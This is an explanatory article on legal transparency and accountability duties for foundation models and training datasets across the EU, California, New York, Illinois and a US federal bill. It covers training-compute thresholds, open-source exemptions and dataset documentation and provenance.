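# Transparency and accountability requirements for foundation models, training datasets and faulty AI systems

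## What the duties are and why they are proposed

Transparency and accountability requirements for artificial intelligence are legal duties on the companies that build large AI models and the organisations that use them. Some require a company to record how it made a model and what data it used. Others require it to publish part of that record, report accidents, repair or withdraw a system that fails, or compensate people the system has harmed. The European Union has the broadest set, much of it in the AI Act of 2024. California, New York and Illinois have passed narrower laws, and three members of the US House of Representatives have proposed a federal one.

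Most of these laws concern large AI models called foundation models, which they define in similar ways. The New York State Senate (2026), in the bill that rewrote the state's RAISE Act, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* use the same wording: a foundation model is trained on a broad data set, designed for general output, and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. In the U.S. Congress, the proposed *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026* (H.R. 8094) adds that such a model generally has at least a billion parameters, which are the numbers adjusted during training. The EU uses the term "general-purpose AI model", which the European Commission's *Article 3* page defines by "significant generality" and competence across many distinct tasks, regardless of how the model is released. Several of the laws narrow their scope further with thresholds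 for computing power, revenue or users.

A training dataset is the text, images or other material from which a model learns. It rarely comes from a single source, so even the company at the head of the chain has suppliers. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual sources, which include public datasets, licensed collections, material that people wrote or labelled, and synthetic data generated for the purpose.

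### From the developer to the patient

A developer ("provider" in EU law) is the company that trains a model or puts it on the market. A deployer, as in EU law, is an organisation that uses an AI system in its own work. Often another company, which the AI Act calls a "downstream provider", builds a product on the developer's model and supplies it to the deployer. The New York and Illinois statutes use "deploy" differently, to mean that a developer makes a model available to others.

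Suppose company A trains a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Company B pays for access to the model, adds its own instructions and some extra training on medical conversations, and sells it as a patient-triage assistant, which asks people about their symptoms and suggests how urgently they need care. Hospital C buys the assistant and puts it on its website, where a patient with chest pain uses it.

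Company A knows where its data came from, what its engineers filtered out and how the model did in tests. Its staff cannot know the data by reading it, since one person reading day and night would need about 80,000 years, and they know little about what happens at hospital C. Company B knows its own instructions and tests. It does not know whether A's data included outdated treatment guidelines, or whether it included the medical exam questions on which the model scored so well, which would make the score nearly worthless. Staff at hospital C can see whom the assistant sent home and what happened to them, but they know almost nothing about the work done at A and B. The patient knows least, though since 2 August 2026 EU rules have required companies to make chatbots identify themselves as AI, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency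 requirements* (2026).

Now suppose the assistant underrates chest pain in women. Staff at hospital C might notice the pattern after some months, but they cannot find the cause. Company B can test whether its own instructions produce the error. If they do not, the remaining possible causes, such as too few accounts of women's heart attacks in the training data, are at company A, whose engineers may not know about the error. The duties are meant to get information about how the model was made from A to B and C, and information about its failures back to A.

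B and C can learn only so much by examining the finished model. Shen and colleagues explain that a model can memorise a passage without ever reproducing it, and that even a determined attempt to extract the training data will recover only part of it. Other facts leave no trace in the model, such as whether the people in a dataset gave their consent or what the workers who labelled it earned. Outsiders depend on company A for those facts.

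Company A could volunteer the information, and some developers do volunteer a good deal, but the overall record is poor. Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) reports how ten developers scored on 100 items of disclosure. Scores ranged from 12 to 54, and no developer revealed how many people relied on its model. Orr's *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (2026) notes that the make-up of training data was still among the most opaque aspects of AI systems in the index's December 2025 edition.

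Social media offers a longer record of voluntary reporting. *Foundation Model Transparency Reports* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues) traces its growth from six companies with transparency reports in 2012 to 88 by 2021. New voluntary reporting from the major platforms then fell steeply, and X stopped updating its transparency pages. Companies that report voluntarily can stop whenever they choose, which is probably the best simple argument for a legal duty. New York's legislators reasoned similarly. They found that the leading developers already published safety plans voluntarily, but that not every developer gave consistent and sufficient information.

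### Keeping records, disclosing and putting things right

The duties fall into three groups. Record-keeping duties require a company to document what it does, ideally as it does it. The AI Act requires this of every developer of a general-purpose model. New York's law has a narrower requirement: a frontier developer (roughly, one that trains the largest models) may black out parts of a safety document before publishing it, but must keep the full text for five years. All the other duties depend on these records. If A's engineers never noted which web pages they discarded, a later order from a court or regulator cannot recover the list.

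Disclosure duties require people who have information to share it with people who lack it. Examples include a public summary of training data and a model card, which is a short document on a model's intended uses, test results and limits. An accident report to a government office is also a disclosure, although its purpose is usually to start a repair.

Other duties are to put things right by correcting a system, taking it off the market or paying for the damage. The AI Act distinguishes withdrawal, which would stop more hospitals from buying company B's triage assistant, from recall, which would require hospital C to return it or switch it off. Compensation comes mainly from other laws, above all the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products regardless of fault. Inside Privacy, a legal blog, lists AI and other software among the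 products the directive now covers.

### Who receives the information, and what for

Under the EU's AI Act, model developers must publish a summary of the content they used for training. Other disclosures need not be public. Regulators can demand the model's technical documentation, and companies that build the model into their own systems are entitled to a separate set of documents. EU-OSHA, the EU's agency for safety at work, lists these two sets of documents as separate annexes to the Act.

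American lawmakers also distinguish between what developers must make public and what only regulators or auditors may see. H.R. 8094 would require a developer to publish some information and submit the rest to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, which would withhold personal data and anything that could compromise the model's security. A company that builds one covered model on another could link to the first developer's disclosures and describe only its own significant changes. In New York, the largest frontier developers must publish their safety plans and confidentially send a state office summaries of the risks from using models internally. In Illinois, an outside auditor will see the unredacted documents, and the public will see a redacted report.

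Some information goes only to a regulator because rivals and attackers can also read public disclosures. A regulator can hold a trade secret without spreading it, but outsiders cannot check what the regulator received or whether its staff acted on it.

An author wants to know whether company A copied her book so that she can ask for a fee or sue. A statement that the data "include copyrighted works" doesn't help her, since that is likely to be true of any dataset this size. She needs what Shen and colleagues call membership access, which lets her submit a title or a passage and learn whether it is in the data. Even if it is, she would have no claim where courts treat training as fair use, the American exception that allows some copying without permission.

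A person whose personal data are in the training set is in much the same position. A general statement that the data contain personal information lets him avoid A's products. He would again need membership access to find out whether his own records are included, and no current policy requires that access, according to Shen and colleagues. Even then, he would depend on privacy law for any remedy.

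Researchers want to test claims as well as read them. They can see from a list of sources whether company A collected widely, but they need a large random sample or the whole dataset to measure how well the data represent, say, older patients. But Shen and colleagues point out that a representative dataset is neither necessary nor sufficient for an unbiased model, because a developer can give more weight to under-represented groups during training. For the triage assistant, test results broken down by sex and age might be more useful than any description of the data.

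Company B needs more practical information. It needs to know what A intended the model for, where the model is known to fail, and when a new version arrives. B can then decide whether to build on the model and what to warn hospital C about. Regulators need enough information to know where to look. Rishi Bommasani told Stanford HAI, "If you don't have transparency, regulators can't even pose the right questions."

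### Transparency and accountability

If company A publishes an honest and detailed account of its data, nothing has yet changed for the author or the patient. Bommasani and colleagues concede that transparency is "not an end unto itself". Under the rules of the Stanford index, a developer that admits to paying its workers less than a living wage still earns the point for disclosing it. Accountability begins when somebody can use the information to make company A change the model or pay for the damage.

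California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to post a summary of their training data. Shen and colleagues observe that it assigns enforcement to no particular agency. If a company posts nothing, the state's attorney general could probably sue under California's unfair competition law, with penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. An author whose book the company copied could also sue under the unfair competition law, but only if the missing disclosure itself, rather than the copying, cost her money. If the company does post a full summary, it gives evidence to people who may sue it for copyright infringement. Given these two risks, a company may well decide to disclose as little as possible.

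The European duties are backed by stronger enforcement powers. Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises developers of general-purpose models, has been able to demand documents, obtain access to a model, require corrective measures and impose fines. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission has also opened a channel through which downstream providers, such as company B, can report the developers they depend on, such as company A. These powers are only four months old, and the AI Act still gives the author and the patient no explicit right to sue.

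Orr thinks better enforcement would not be enough. People who know what is in a dataset still know little about why it is there, and they cannot contest the choice without knowing the reasons. For instance, developers do not reveal how their web crawlers (programs that collect pages) decide which pages to fetch first, although researchers have found that such choices can favour older, well-linked, English-language sources. Orr's argument seems right for the chest-pain case, where it would be useful to know why A's engineers judged their medical data good enough. It is less convincing for the author, who needs to know only whether her book is in the dataset, because any grounds she has to object would come from copyright law.

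Some evidence suggests that publicity works without legal force. Bommasani and colleagues recount how campaign groups ranked internet companies on their openness and Twitter revamped its reports to follow published best practices. But the improvement was in reporting, which is weaker evidence about conduct. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandated transparency more modestly, as the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up.

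A remedy can also work without much public disclosure. Under the Product Liability Directive, an injured patient does not have to prove that anyone was careless, so she can claim compensation without having read a training-data summary. She must still show that the product was defective, and for that she may need documents from A or B. The law firm Reed Smith notes that the directive broadens disclosure obligations and adds presumptions that ease the claimant's burden of proof.

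### The main laws and proposals

As of early December 2026, these instruments are at different stages. According to the law firm CMS, the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them until a year later. EU lawmakers have postponed the duties for high-risk systems, those used in sensitive fields such as health care, to December 2027 and August 2028. AB 2013 has applied since January 2026. Elon Musk's xAI challenged it as a violation of free speech and trade secrets. A federal court ruled against xAI in March, and the company is appealing.

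California's other law, SB 53, was the first of the state laws on frontier models. It was signed in September 2025, according to an encyclopedia entry on the *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. New York's governor signed the final RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. Illinois's law was signed on 6 July 2026, according to Wilson Sonsini. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws together as a de facto national standard, because the big developers operate in all three states. President Trump has ordered the attorney general to challenge burdensome state AI laws, but AP's *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* found no sign of such a lawsuit by June 2026. In Congress, LegiScan's *US HB8094* (2026) shows no action on the federal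 bill since it was referred to committee.

| Instrument | Date | Status in early December 2026 | Type of duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force 1 August 2024 | General-purpose model rules enforceable since 2 August 2026; high-risk duties postponed | Records, disclosure, correction |
| California AB 2013 | In effect 1 January 2026 | In effect; xAI's appeal pending | Disclosure to the public |
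| California SB 53 | Signed September 2025 | Enacted | Disclosure to the public and the state |
| New York RAISE Act | Final version signed 27 March 2026 | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Records; disclosure to the public and the state |
| Illinois frontier law (SB 315) | Signed 6 July 2026 | Takes effect 1 January 2027; safety-plan and audit duties from 1 January 2028 | Records; disclosure to the public and the state; outside audit |
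| US bill H.R. 8094 | Introduced 26 March 2026 | In House committee at last listing; not law | Disclosure to the public and the FTC |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Adopted 2024 | National laws due by 9 December 2026; covers products marketed after 8 December 2026 | Compensation |

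## Deciding which models and companies are covered

Most of these laws apply only to models above a certain size, usually measured by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Training compute is counted in floating-point operations (FLOPs), each of which is a single addition or multiplication. A developer can work out the total before training starts, because it depends mainly on how many parameters the model has and how many tokens it is trained on.

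### Estimating training compute

The standard estimate is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The 6 is roughly the number of operations that training requires per parameter for each token. When a model processes a token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 operations. The computer then works backwards through the model to find how each parameter should change, which takes about 4 more. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, only those are counted.

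Company A's model has 70 billion parameters and learned from 15 trillion tokens, so training it took 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. A cloud company could check this figure against the chip time it rented out, without seeing the model. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) calculates that one Nvidia A100 chip running at full speed for a week performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. Company A would therefore need at least 33,000 chip-weeks, or 1,000 chips for almost eight months.

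### The EU and Californian thresholds

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Company A's model took 63 times that much compute. The test is only indicative. A model that only transcribes speech is not covered even at 10^24 FLOP, because it lacks the generality that the AI Act requires. The guidelines are the Commission's interpretation of the Act, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding one.

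The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches the most advanced models. The Act places such a model in a higher tier for models with "systemic risk", and its developer must then assess and reduce those risks, among other duties. Company A's model reaches 63 percent of this threshold. It would have crossed the threshold if A had trained it on 24 trillion tokens instead of 15 trillion.

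*California SB 53* (2025) sets a threshold ten times higher. It defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, so A's model, trained with about one-sixteenth of that, does not qualify.

Now suppose company A trains a larger model, with 400 billion parameters and 40 trillion tokens. The training takes 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly ten times the EU's higher threshold but 4 percent short of California's. SB 53 also counts the compute used for any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training in which the model tries things and gets rewarded for good results), so further training worth a little over 4 percent of the original run would make the model subject to the law.

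In the EU, a company must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model's training compute has crossed or will cross 10^25 FLOP. Companies have to plan their computing in advance, so they will often learn this before training begins. A company can argue that its model is less capable than its training compute would indicate, but it carries the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. It can't avoid the systemic-risk tier by citing its safeguards. The Commission can also place a model in the tier on its own initiative, even if the model is below the threshold.

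### When company B becomes a provider

Company B trains A's 70-billion-parameter model on a further 10 billion tokens of medical conversations, which takes 4.2 × 10^21 FLOP. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that significantly modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of the modified version. The indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. A third of A's training compute is 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP. B used one five-hundredth of that, and would have to train on 5 trillion tokens to reach it. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, companies will become providers in this way only in exceptional circumstances.

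But B may not know A's figure. If B can't estimate it either, the limit becomes a third of 10^23 FLOP, because A's model is below the systemic-risk tier. For a model in that tier, it would be a third of 10^25 FLOP. For A's model, the limit therefore drops from 5 trillion tokens to about 80 billion. B is still under the limit by a factor of eight, but a company doing more fine-tuning could become a provider just because A didn't disclose its figure. This seems backwards, and it gives B a good reason to ask for the figure before signing a contract.

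If B did cross the limit, it would have to document only its own changes and account only for the data it had added. But if the base model were in the systemic-risk tier, B would take on all of that tier's duties for the modified model. The reasoning is that A could not have foreseen how so large a change would alter the risks. Either way, B has separate duties as the maker of the triage assistant, an AI system built on the model.

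It may be unclear who modified the model. If B fine-tunes it through A's online service and A controls the resulting parameters, the Commission may treat A as the modifier.

SB 53 defines a frontier developer by the computing power that the developer itself has used or intends to use, and it has no one-third rule. So a company apparently could not become a frontier developer by lightly fine-tuning someone else's very large model.

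### Revenue, users and downloads

SB 53 classes a frontier developer as "large" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Only large developers have to publish a safety framework, while smaller ones must provide a basic report on each new frontier model and report serious incidents. A start-up that had spent heavily on training but sold almost nothing would therefore have the lighter duties.

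The federal bill H.R. 8094 casts a wider net. The U.S. Congress text covers any company that provides the use of a foundation model, or services from one, if the model meets any one of four tests:

- It performs well, or someone could easily modify it to perform well, at tasks that could pose a significant risk to security, public health, civil rights or consumer protection.
- It has more than 10 million monthly users, including people who reach it through other companies' products.
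- It has more than 10 million monthly downloads.
- Its training took more than 10^26 operations.

Company A's 70-billion-parameter model fails the compute test by a wide margin but could easily pass the user test. Read literally, the bill would then cover company B as well, even if only a few thousand people used the triage assistant, because it counts the users of the model rather than B's own customers. The capability test is much vaguer, and the bill gives no way to measure capability. The bill would let the FTC update the test's number of "monthly output instances", but the test contains no such number, so the reference looks like a leftover from an earlier draft.

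AB 2013 has no size limit. It applies to generative AI systems that the public in California can use and that were released or substantially modified since 1 January 2022, according to the summary of existing law in the State of California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*. A hobbyist who puts a small image generator online must describe its training data, just as company A must.

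| Rule | Threshold | A's model, 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP | Larger model, 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose model | 10^23 FLOP, plus general abilities | Yes | Yes |
| EU, systemic risk | 10^25 FLOP, or a Commission decision | No, unless the Commission decides otherwise | Yes |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations; heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | No | No, until later training adds about 4 percent |
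| H.R. 8094 (not law) | 10^26 operations, or capability, users or downloads | Only on capability, users or downloads | Only on capability, users or downloads, until later training adds about 4 percent |
| California AB 2013 | None | Yes, if Californians can use it | Yes, if Californians can use it |

### Open-source models

The AI Act partly exempts models that anyone may download, use, change and pass on, provided the developer also publishes the parameters and information on the model's architecture and use. If A released its 70-billion-parameter model on those terms, it would not have to write technical documentation for regulators or for companies such as B. It also would not need a representative in the EU if it were based elsewhere. It would still need a copyright policy and a public summary of its training data. The European Commission explains that publishing a model's parameters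 doesn't necessarily reveal much about the data used to train it.

The exemption is narrower than the everyday use of "open source" suggests. A licence does not qualify if it permits only research or requires a fee above a certain number of users. The developer also loses the exemption if it offers the model only on its own website and charges for access or shows advertisements there. The licence may include some proportionate restrictions on dangerous uses. No licence exempts a model in the systemic-risk tier, so A would have to meet every duty for the 400-billion-parameter model even if it gave the model away.

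H.R. 8094 would exempt a "fully open-source model" of any size from all its disclosure rules, but it does not define the term. If "fully" means that the developer has also published the training data, the public loses little from the exemption. If publishing the parameters is enough, a developer could keep its data secret and avoid every disclosure in the bill, including the description of training data that the EU still requires for open-source models. SB 53 has no open-source exemption in its definitions, so an open model trained with more than 10^26 operations counts like any other.

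### Models released before August 2025

Under the AI Act, developers of general-purpose models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. A company that released its model there in June 2025 still has eight months, while one that released its model in September 2025 had to comply from the day of release.

The European Commission treats a model as the same model, whatever changes its developer makes after the main training run. So Company A could apparently keep fine-tuning and re-releasing its June 2025 model and still have the later deadline, but it would have to comply at once for a new model trained from scratch.

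### How good a measure is training compute?

Heim and Koessler make the fullest case for compute thresholds. Models trained with more compute tend to predict text better, and better prediction tends to bring broader abilities, some of them dangerous. Training compute is easy to calculate and is available before release, when a regulator can still act. It also rises with development cost, so a threshold spares most small companies without a separate exemption. A developer that cuts training compute to stay below the threshold will usually end up with a weaker model, which is roughly what the regulator would want.

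Some advocates of compute thresholds want to use training compute only to decide which models get a closer look, and to base safety requirements on tests of the model itself. The EU AI Act largely works this way, since a developer whose model crosses 10^25 FLOP must evaluate it, but the threshold doesn't determine the result.

But the link between compute and ability has weakened since they wrote. They recommended counting only the main training run, because later training usually took about 1 percent as much computing, and no more than about 14 percent in the cases they knew, apart from one small robotics model. That advice is now out of date. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, and writers from Google DeepMind's policy newsletter describe how reasoning training can raise a model's ability with little extra computing. OpenAI's o1, probably built on GPT-4o with less than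 10 percent extra computing, scored 77 percent on a test of hard science questions, compared with 48 percent for GPT-4o. Part of the gain came from letting the model think for longer when it answers, which doesn't add to training compute.

The computing used in training is even harder to count for distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a large one. Most rules count only the small model's training and leave out the large model's. Of the two main laws, the AI Act includes in its recitals the computing used to generate synthetic training data, while SB 53 does not mention it, so the same model could have a different official total under each law.

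*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports figures from Anthropic showing that most Claude models released in 2026 were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. That total includes later training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong.

SB 53 may still cover Anthropic. One model above the threshold makes a company a frontier developer, and Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, pointed out that Anthropic's largest models may well exceed it. But a developer must provide a report on release only for a frontier model, and must report an incident only if a frontier model was involved. For its other models, SB 53 merely encourages incident reports. So the law probably covers Anthropic but not most of the Claude models it released this year, and a rival that kept every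 model just below 10^26 would not be covered at all.

According to the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that relying on a training compute threshold of 10^26 FLOPs had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, outside the rules. Since June 2026, Anthropic has proposed a threshold of 10^25 FLOPs for large developers, which McCandlish expects to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors.

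The opposite worry is that fixed compute thresholds will soon cover too many models. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, projected total spending on AI computing and divided it among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. Their median forecast was 77 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2026 and 165 by the end of 2028, with a 90 percent range of 103 to 306 for 2028. Above 10^26 FLOP, they expected 24 models by the end of 2026 and 81 by the end of 2028. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gave a similar estimate of about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, although its scenarios ranged from 10 to 80.

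The agreement between the two forecasts is weaker evidence than it looks, because both use the same Epoch AI database, which relies partly on outside estimates of training compute. McCandlish says that outsiders have generally overestimated the compute used to train Claude. If they have done the same for other companies, fewer models than forecast will cross each threshold. The forecasts also count models released anywhere in the world, including some that no one will offer in the EU or California. Even so, the number of models above any fixed threshold is very likely to grow each year, giving regulators more work.

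There are reasonable cases for both raising and lowering the thresholds. David Sacks warned that the 10^25 compute threshold in a draft federal bill written by Anthropic would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). A revenue test would answer much of that objection, but revenue is a poor guide to danger because a start-up can use investors' money to train a powerful model before it has any customers. SB 53 handles this fairly well by placing light duties on every frontier developer and heavier ones on those with high revenue, though it would probably work better with the lower compute threshold.

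Kumar and Manning also examine a threshold that moves with the largest training run so far. Around 15 new models a year would fall within a factor of ten of that run, a steady number that a regulator could plan for. But companies usually keep their compute figures secret, so a developer might not know whether it was covered without learning its competitors' totals.

Testing capabilities directly would come closest to measuring what legislators care about, but nobody can test a model before it exists, and a developer whose duties depended on the score would have a reason to test less thoroughly. User numbers are easier to count but become available even later, after the public is already exposed. They suit duties that concern everyday harm much better than duties for a model that could help someone build a weapon, since one user may be enough to cause that harm. None of these measures would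 single out the triage assistant, which has modest compute and few users but could still send home a patient who is having a heart attack. The EU relies on its separate rules for high-risk uses to cover such systems.

A compute threshold combined with a power to add capable models below it therefore seems the best available option. The EU already has both, and the Commission can adjust its 10^25 threshold without a new Act. California's threshold is harder to change. The state's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to SB 53's definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after, but only the Legislature can adopt them. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, lists the choice of which companies to cover among the early decisions that will shape how California manages AI risks for years.

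## Documenting a training dataset

According to Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, a company filling in the EU's public summary of its training data needs general information, a list of data sources and an account of how it processed the data. This is mostly clerical work if the company's engineers kept good records, but otherwise the company will have to guess at parts of the summary.

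The best-known template for records of this kind is the datasheet. In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) borrowed the idea from the electronics industry, where every component comes with a sheet listing its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. They tried the datasheet's questions on two well-known datasets and on product teams at two large US technology companies, and revised them for about two years. Teams were more likely to answer questions about law and ethics when these weren't in a separate section, so Gebru and colleagues spread them through the other sections. They also replaced questions about legal compliance with questions of fact after lawyers reviewed the draft. The published version (2021) has 50 questions in seven sections.

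A datasheet can be wrong. In an earlier draft of "Datasheets for Datasets", Gebru and colleagues said they did not intend datasheets to track provenance or versions, or to prove what a dataset contains. Company A therefore needs logs and files to support each answer in its datasheet.

### From purpose to maintenance

The first questions are why the dataset exists, who made it and who paid for it. The answers for A's corpus as a whole are too obvious to help much, but answers for each source are more useful. A's engineers should keep a dated note of why they added each source, such as a collection of patient forums, along with the contract if A paid for it.

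The documentation should describe the dataset's composition, including what each item is, how many items there are, whether they are a sample of something larger, and whether they include errors, duplicates or personal data. The evidence for this is a manifest, which lists every file with its source, size and hash (a short code calculated from the file's contents, which changes if anyone alters the file). Hugging Face's *Policy Questions Blog 1* argues that knowing which data sources went into which dataset is necessary for accountability, though not sufficient. A good manifest records those sources. The developer should also keep the results of any search for medical exam questions in the corpus.

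The collection questions cover how the developer got the data, what software it used, over what period, and whether the people concerned knew and consented. For each web page, A should log the address, the time of the visit, the crawler's name and version, and any opt-out signal. The most common signal is robots.txt, a file in which a website's owner lists pages that crawlers should not visit. The crawler's name matters because owners can set different rules for different crawlers, for example allowing a search engine's crawler but blocking A's.

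For datasets that A bought or downloaded, it should save the licence text, the date and the place the copy came from. A licence label alone isn't enough. *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li et al., 2026) describes how Books3, a collection of 196,640 books from a pirate library, circulated under the MIT licence, which normally lets people reuse a work freely. In Bartz v. Anthropic, a US court held that training on the books was fair use but that acquiring and keeping pirated copies was not, and Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion. Two companies could therefore train on the same book and face very different claims, depending on where each got its copy.

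For cleaning, A should keep the code and settings of every filter, the order in which the filters ran, and a count of what each one removed. For labelling, it should keep the written instructions, the list of categories and some measure of how often labellers agreed. *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (2020), a study of image labelling, found that categories are set from the top down, so a labelling firm may not know the reasons for them. It recommends that the firm and its client write the documentation together. A should also record which vendors it used and what the workers earned, although Shen and colleagues list no requirement in AB 2013, the AI Act or the EU's data protection law to disclose either.

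The dataset's creator can use the section on uses to warn potential users. *Datasheets for Datasets* includes a question about tasks for which nobody should use the dataset. The template in *Data Cards* (2022), a related format, limits this to known problems because nobody can list every possible use. An entry such as "Few first-hand accounts of heart attacks in women" would be valuable to a company considering the dataset. Licence conditions, such as a ban on commercial use, also belong in this section.

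The distribution questions apply even if A shares its corpus only within the company. If a source turns out to be bad, A can find the models to examine from a log of which team received which version and which models they trained on it. Maintenance covers who is responsible for the data, how they correct it and how long they may keep it. The main evidence is a deletion log that records the date, the reason, the hash of each deleted item and the models already trained on it. A's engineers can use the hashes to check whether a deleted file is back in the corpus, without keeping the file itself. But a hash matches only an exact copy, so the check would miss a slightly different version of the same page.

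### What company A can record cheaply

Suppose all of A's 15 trillion tokens come from the web, the average page yields 1,000 tokens, and A keeps one page in ten. Its crawler then visits 150 billion pages. A log entry with the address, time, crawler version, opt-out status, filter scores and hash takes about 200 bytes, so the whole log, including the discarded pages, takes 30 terabytes. Storing it at two cents per gigabyte a month costs $600 a month, which is trivial for a company that can rent 1,000 chips for eight months.

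Storing the original pages, at 100 kilobytes each, would take up 15 petabytes and cost $300,000 a month before compression. The pages would also include personal data and pirated text that A has good reason not to keep. A sensible compromise is to log everything and save the full pages only for a random sample and for sensitive topics such as medicine.

| Fact | While collecting | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
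| Share of each website or language | Automatic count | A can recount it from the final text and the addresses |
| Opt-out signal on the day of the visit | One field per page | Mostly lost, because owners change their files; web archives hold some old copies |
| Pages that the filters discarded | Address and filter score | Lost, unless A kept the original pages |
| Other places where a passage appeared | List of addresses when removing duplicates | Lost once A keeps only one copy |
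| Licence on the day of download | Saved copy of the text | Uncertain if the owner has changed or removed it |
| Reason for a filter setting | A few sentences | Whatever the staff remember, if they still work there |

The row on duplicates is easy to overlook. If a chapter of the author's book appeared on both her publisher's website and a pirate site, A's software probably kept one copy and deleted the other. Without the list of addresses, A can still find the chapter in its corpus, but it may not be able to tell her everywhere it took the text from.

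Even a careful team will fail to recover some facts about a dataset later. Gebru and colleagues wrote an example datasheet for a dataset of film reviews that its creators had documented unusually well, but still had to mark some answers as unknown.

### How records disappear when people copy datasets

Much of A's data will come from other people's collections, which may themselves combine older ones. Mahari, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *The Data Provenance Initiative*, measured how well records are preserved when data is reused in this way. They traced 1,858 text datasets, from 44 popular collections used for fine-tuning, back to their creators' own statements. GitHub, Hugging Face and Papers with Code, three sites where developers find datasets, listed no licence for 69 to 72 percent of them. Tracing by hand reduced that to about 30 percent, so most of the missing licences existed but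 had not been passed on with the data.

Mahari and colleagues also report that the sites' entries were too permissive for 29 percent of the datasets on GitHub, 27 percent on Hugging Face and 16 percent on Papers with Code. However, these rates count a blank entry as too permissive if the creator had barred commercial use. Even where Hugging Face stated a licence, for 569 of the datasets, it put only 260 in the right category. In 122 cases the label allowed commercial use but the creator's licence did not. In nearly all the other incorrect cases, the team could find no licence from the creator. One common cause of errors was that people had taken the licence on a project's code for a licence on its data.

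The original sources were harder to recover than the licences. Volunteers went through about 500 academic papers by hand to find where the text had come from, but 7 percent of the datasets still drew on unidentified web pages. This manual work is feasible for a company with 1,858 datasets, but not for one with 15 billion pages.

Two audits from 2026 trace the records further, from datasets to models on Hugging Face and then to applications on GitHub. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,015 datasets labelled with permissive licences, which allow almost any use provided that people pass on the licence text and the copyright notice. The licence text was missing from 96.5 percent of the datasets. Where a dataset had both the text and the notice, only 28 percent of the models trained on it kept the notice. By comparison, 74 percent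 of the GitHub applications had both, which suggests that developers can learn to include them but that AI developers have not yet done so.

The later audit, *Don't Trust the Label*, covers 232,270 chains, each running from one dataset through one model to one application. In 62.3 percent of them, at least one of the three had no declared licence. Where all three declared a licence, permissive terms survived from dataset to application 95 percent of the time, while every type of licence with stronger conditions survived less than 7 percent of the time. One model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, has a permissive label and appears in 1,656 applications. Of its 21 declared training datasets, nine have no licence and three require anyone who adapts them to keep the same terms.

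This is strong evidence that information gets lost but weaker evidence that anyone broke the law, because it comes from comparing labels, and courts have not settled when a dataset's licence binds a model trained on it. The chains also overlap heavily, so a few well-known datasets contribute much of the totals. A tenth of the unlicensed datasets accounted for 89.5 percent of the cases in which a model with a declared licence was trained on an unlicensed dataset. Clearing up the status of a few dozen or a few hundred datasets would therefore fix most of the problem. However, only 7.1 percent of models on Hugging Face declare their training datasets, and neither audit could trace the rest.

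### Other formats and standards

Several other formats record similar information to the datasheet. Data statements, which Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed in 2018, are for language data. They mainly describe who wrote or spoke the text, which variety of a language they used, and who labelled it. They would suit B's medical conversations well. A dataset nutrition label is a short standard summary, like the panel on a food packet, for someone deciding quickly whether a dataset is suitable. Its recent version includes some questions taken from the datasheet.

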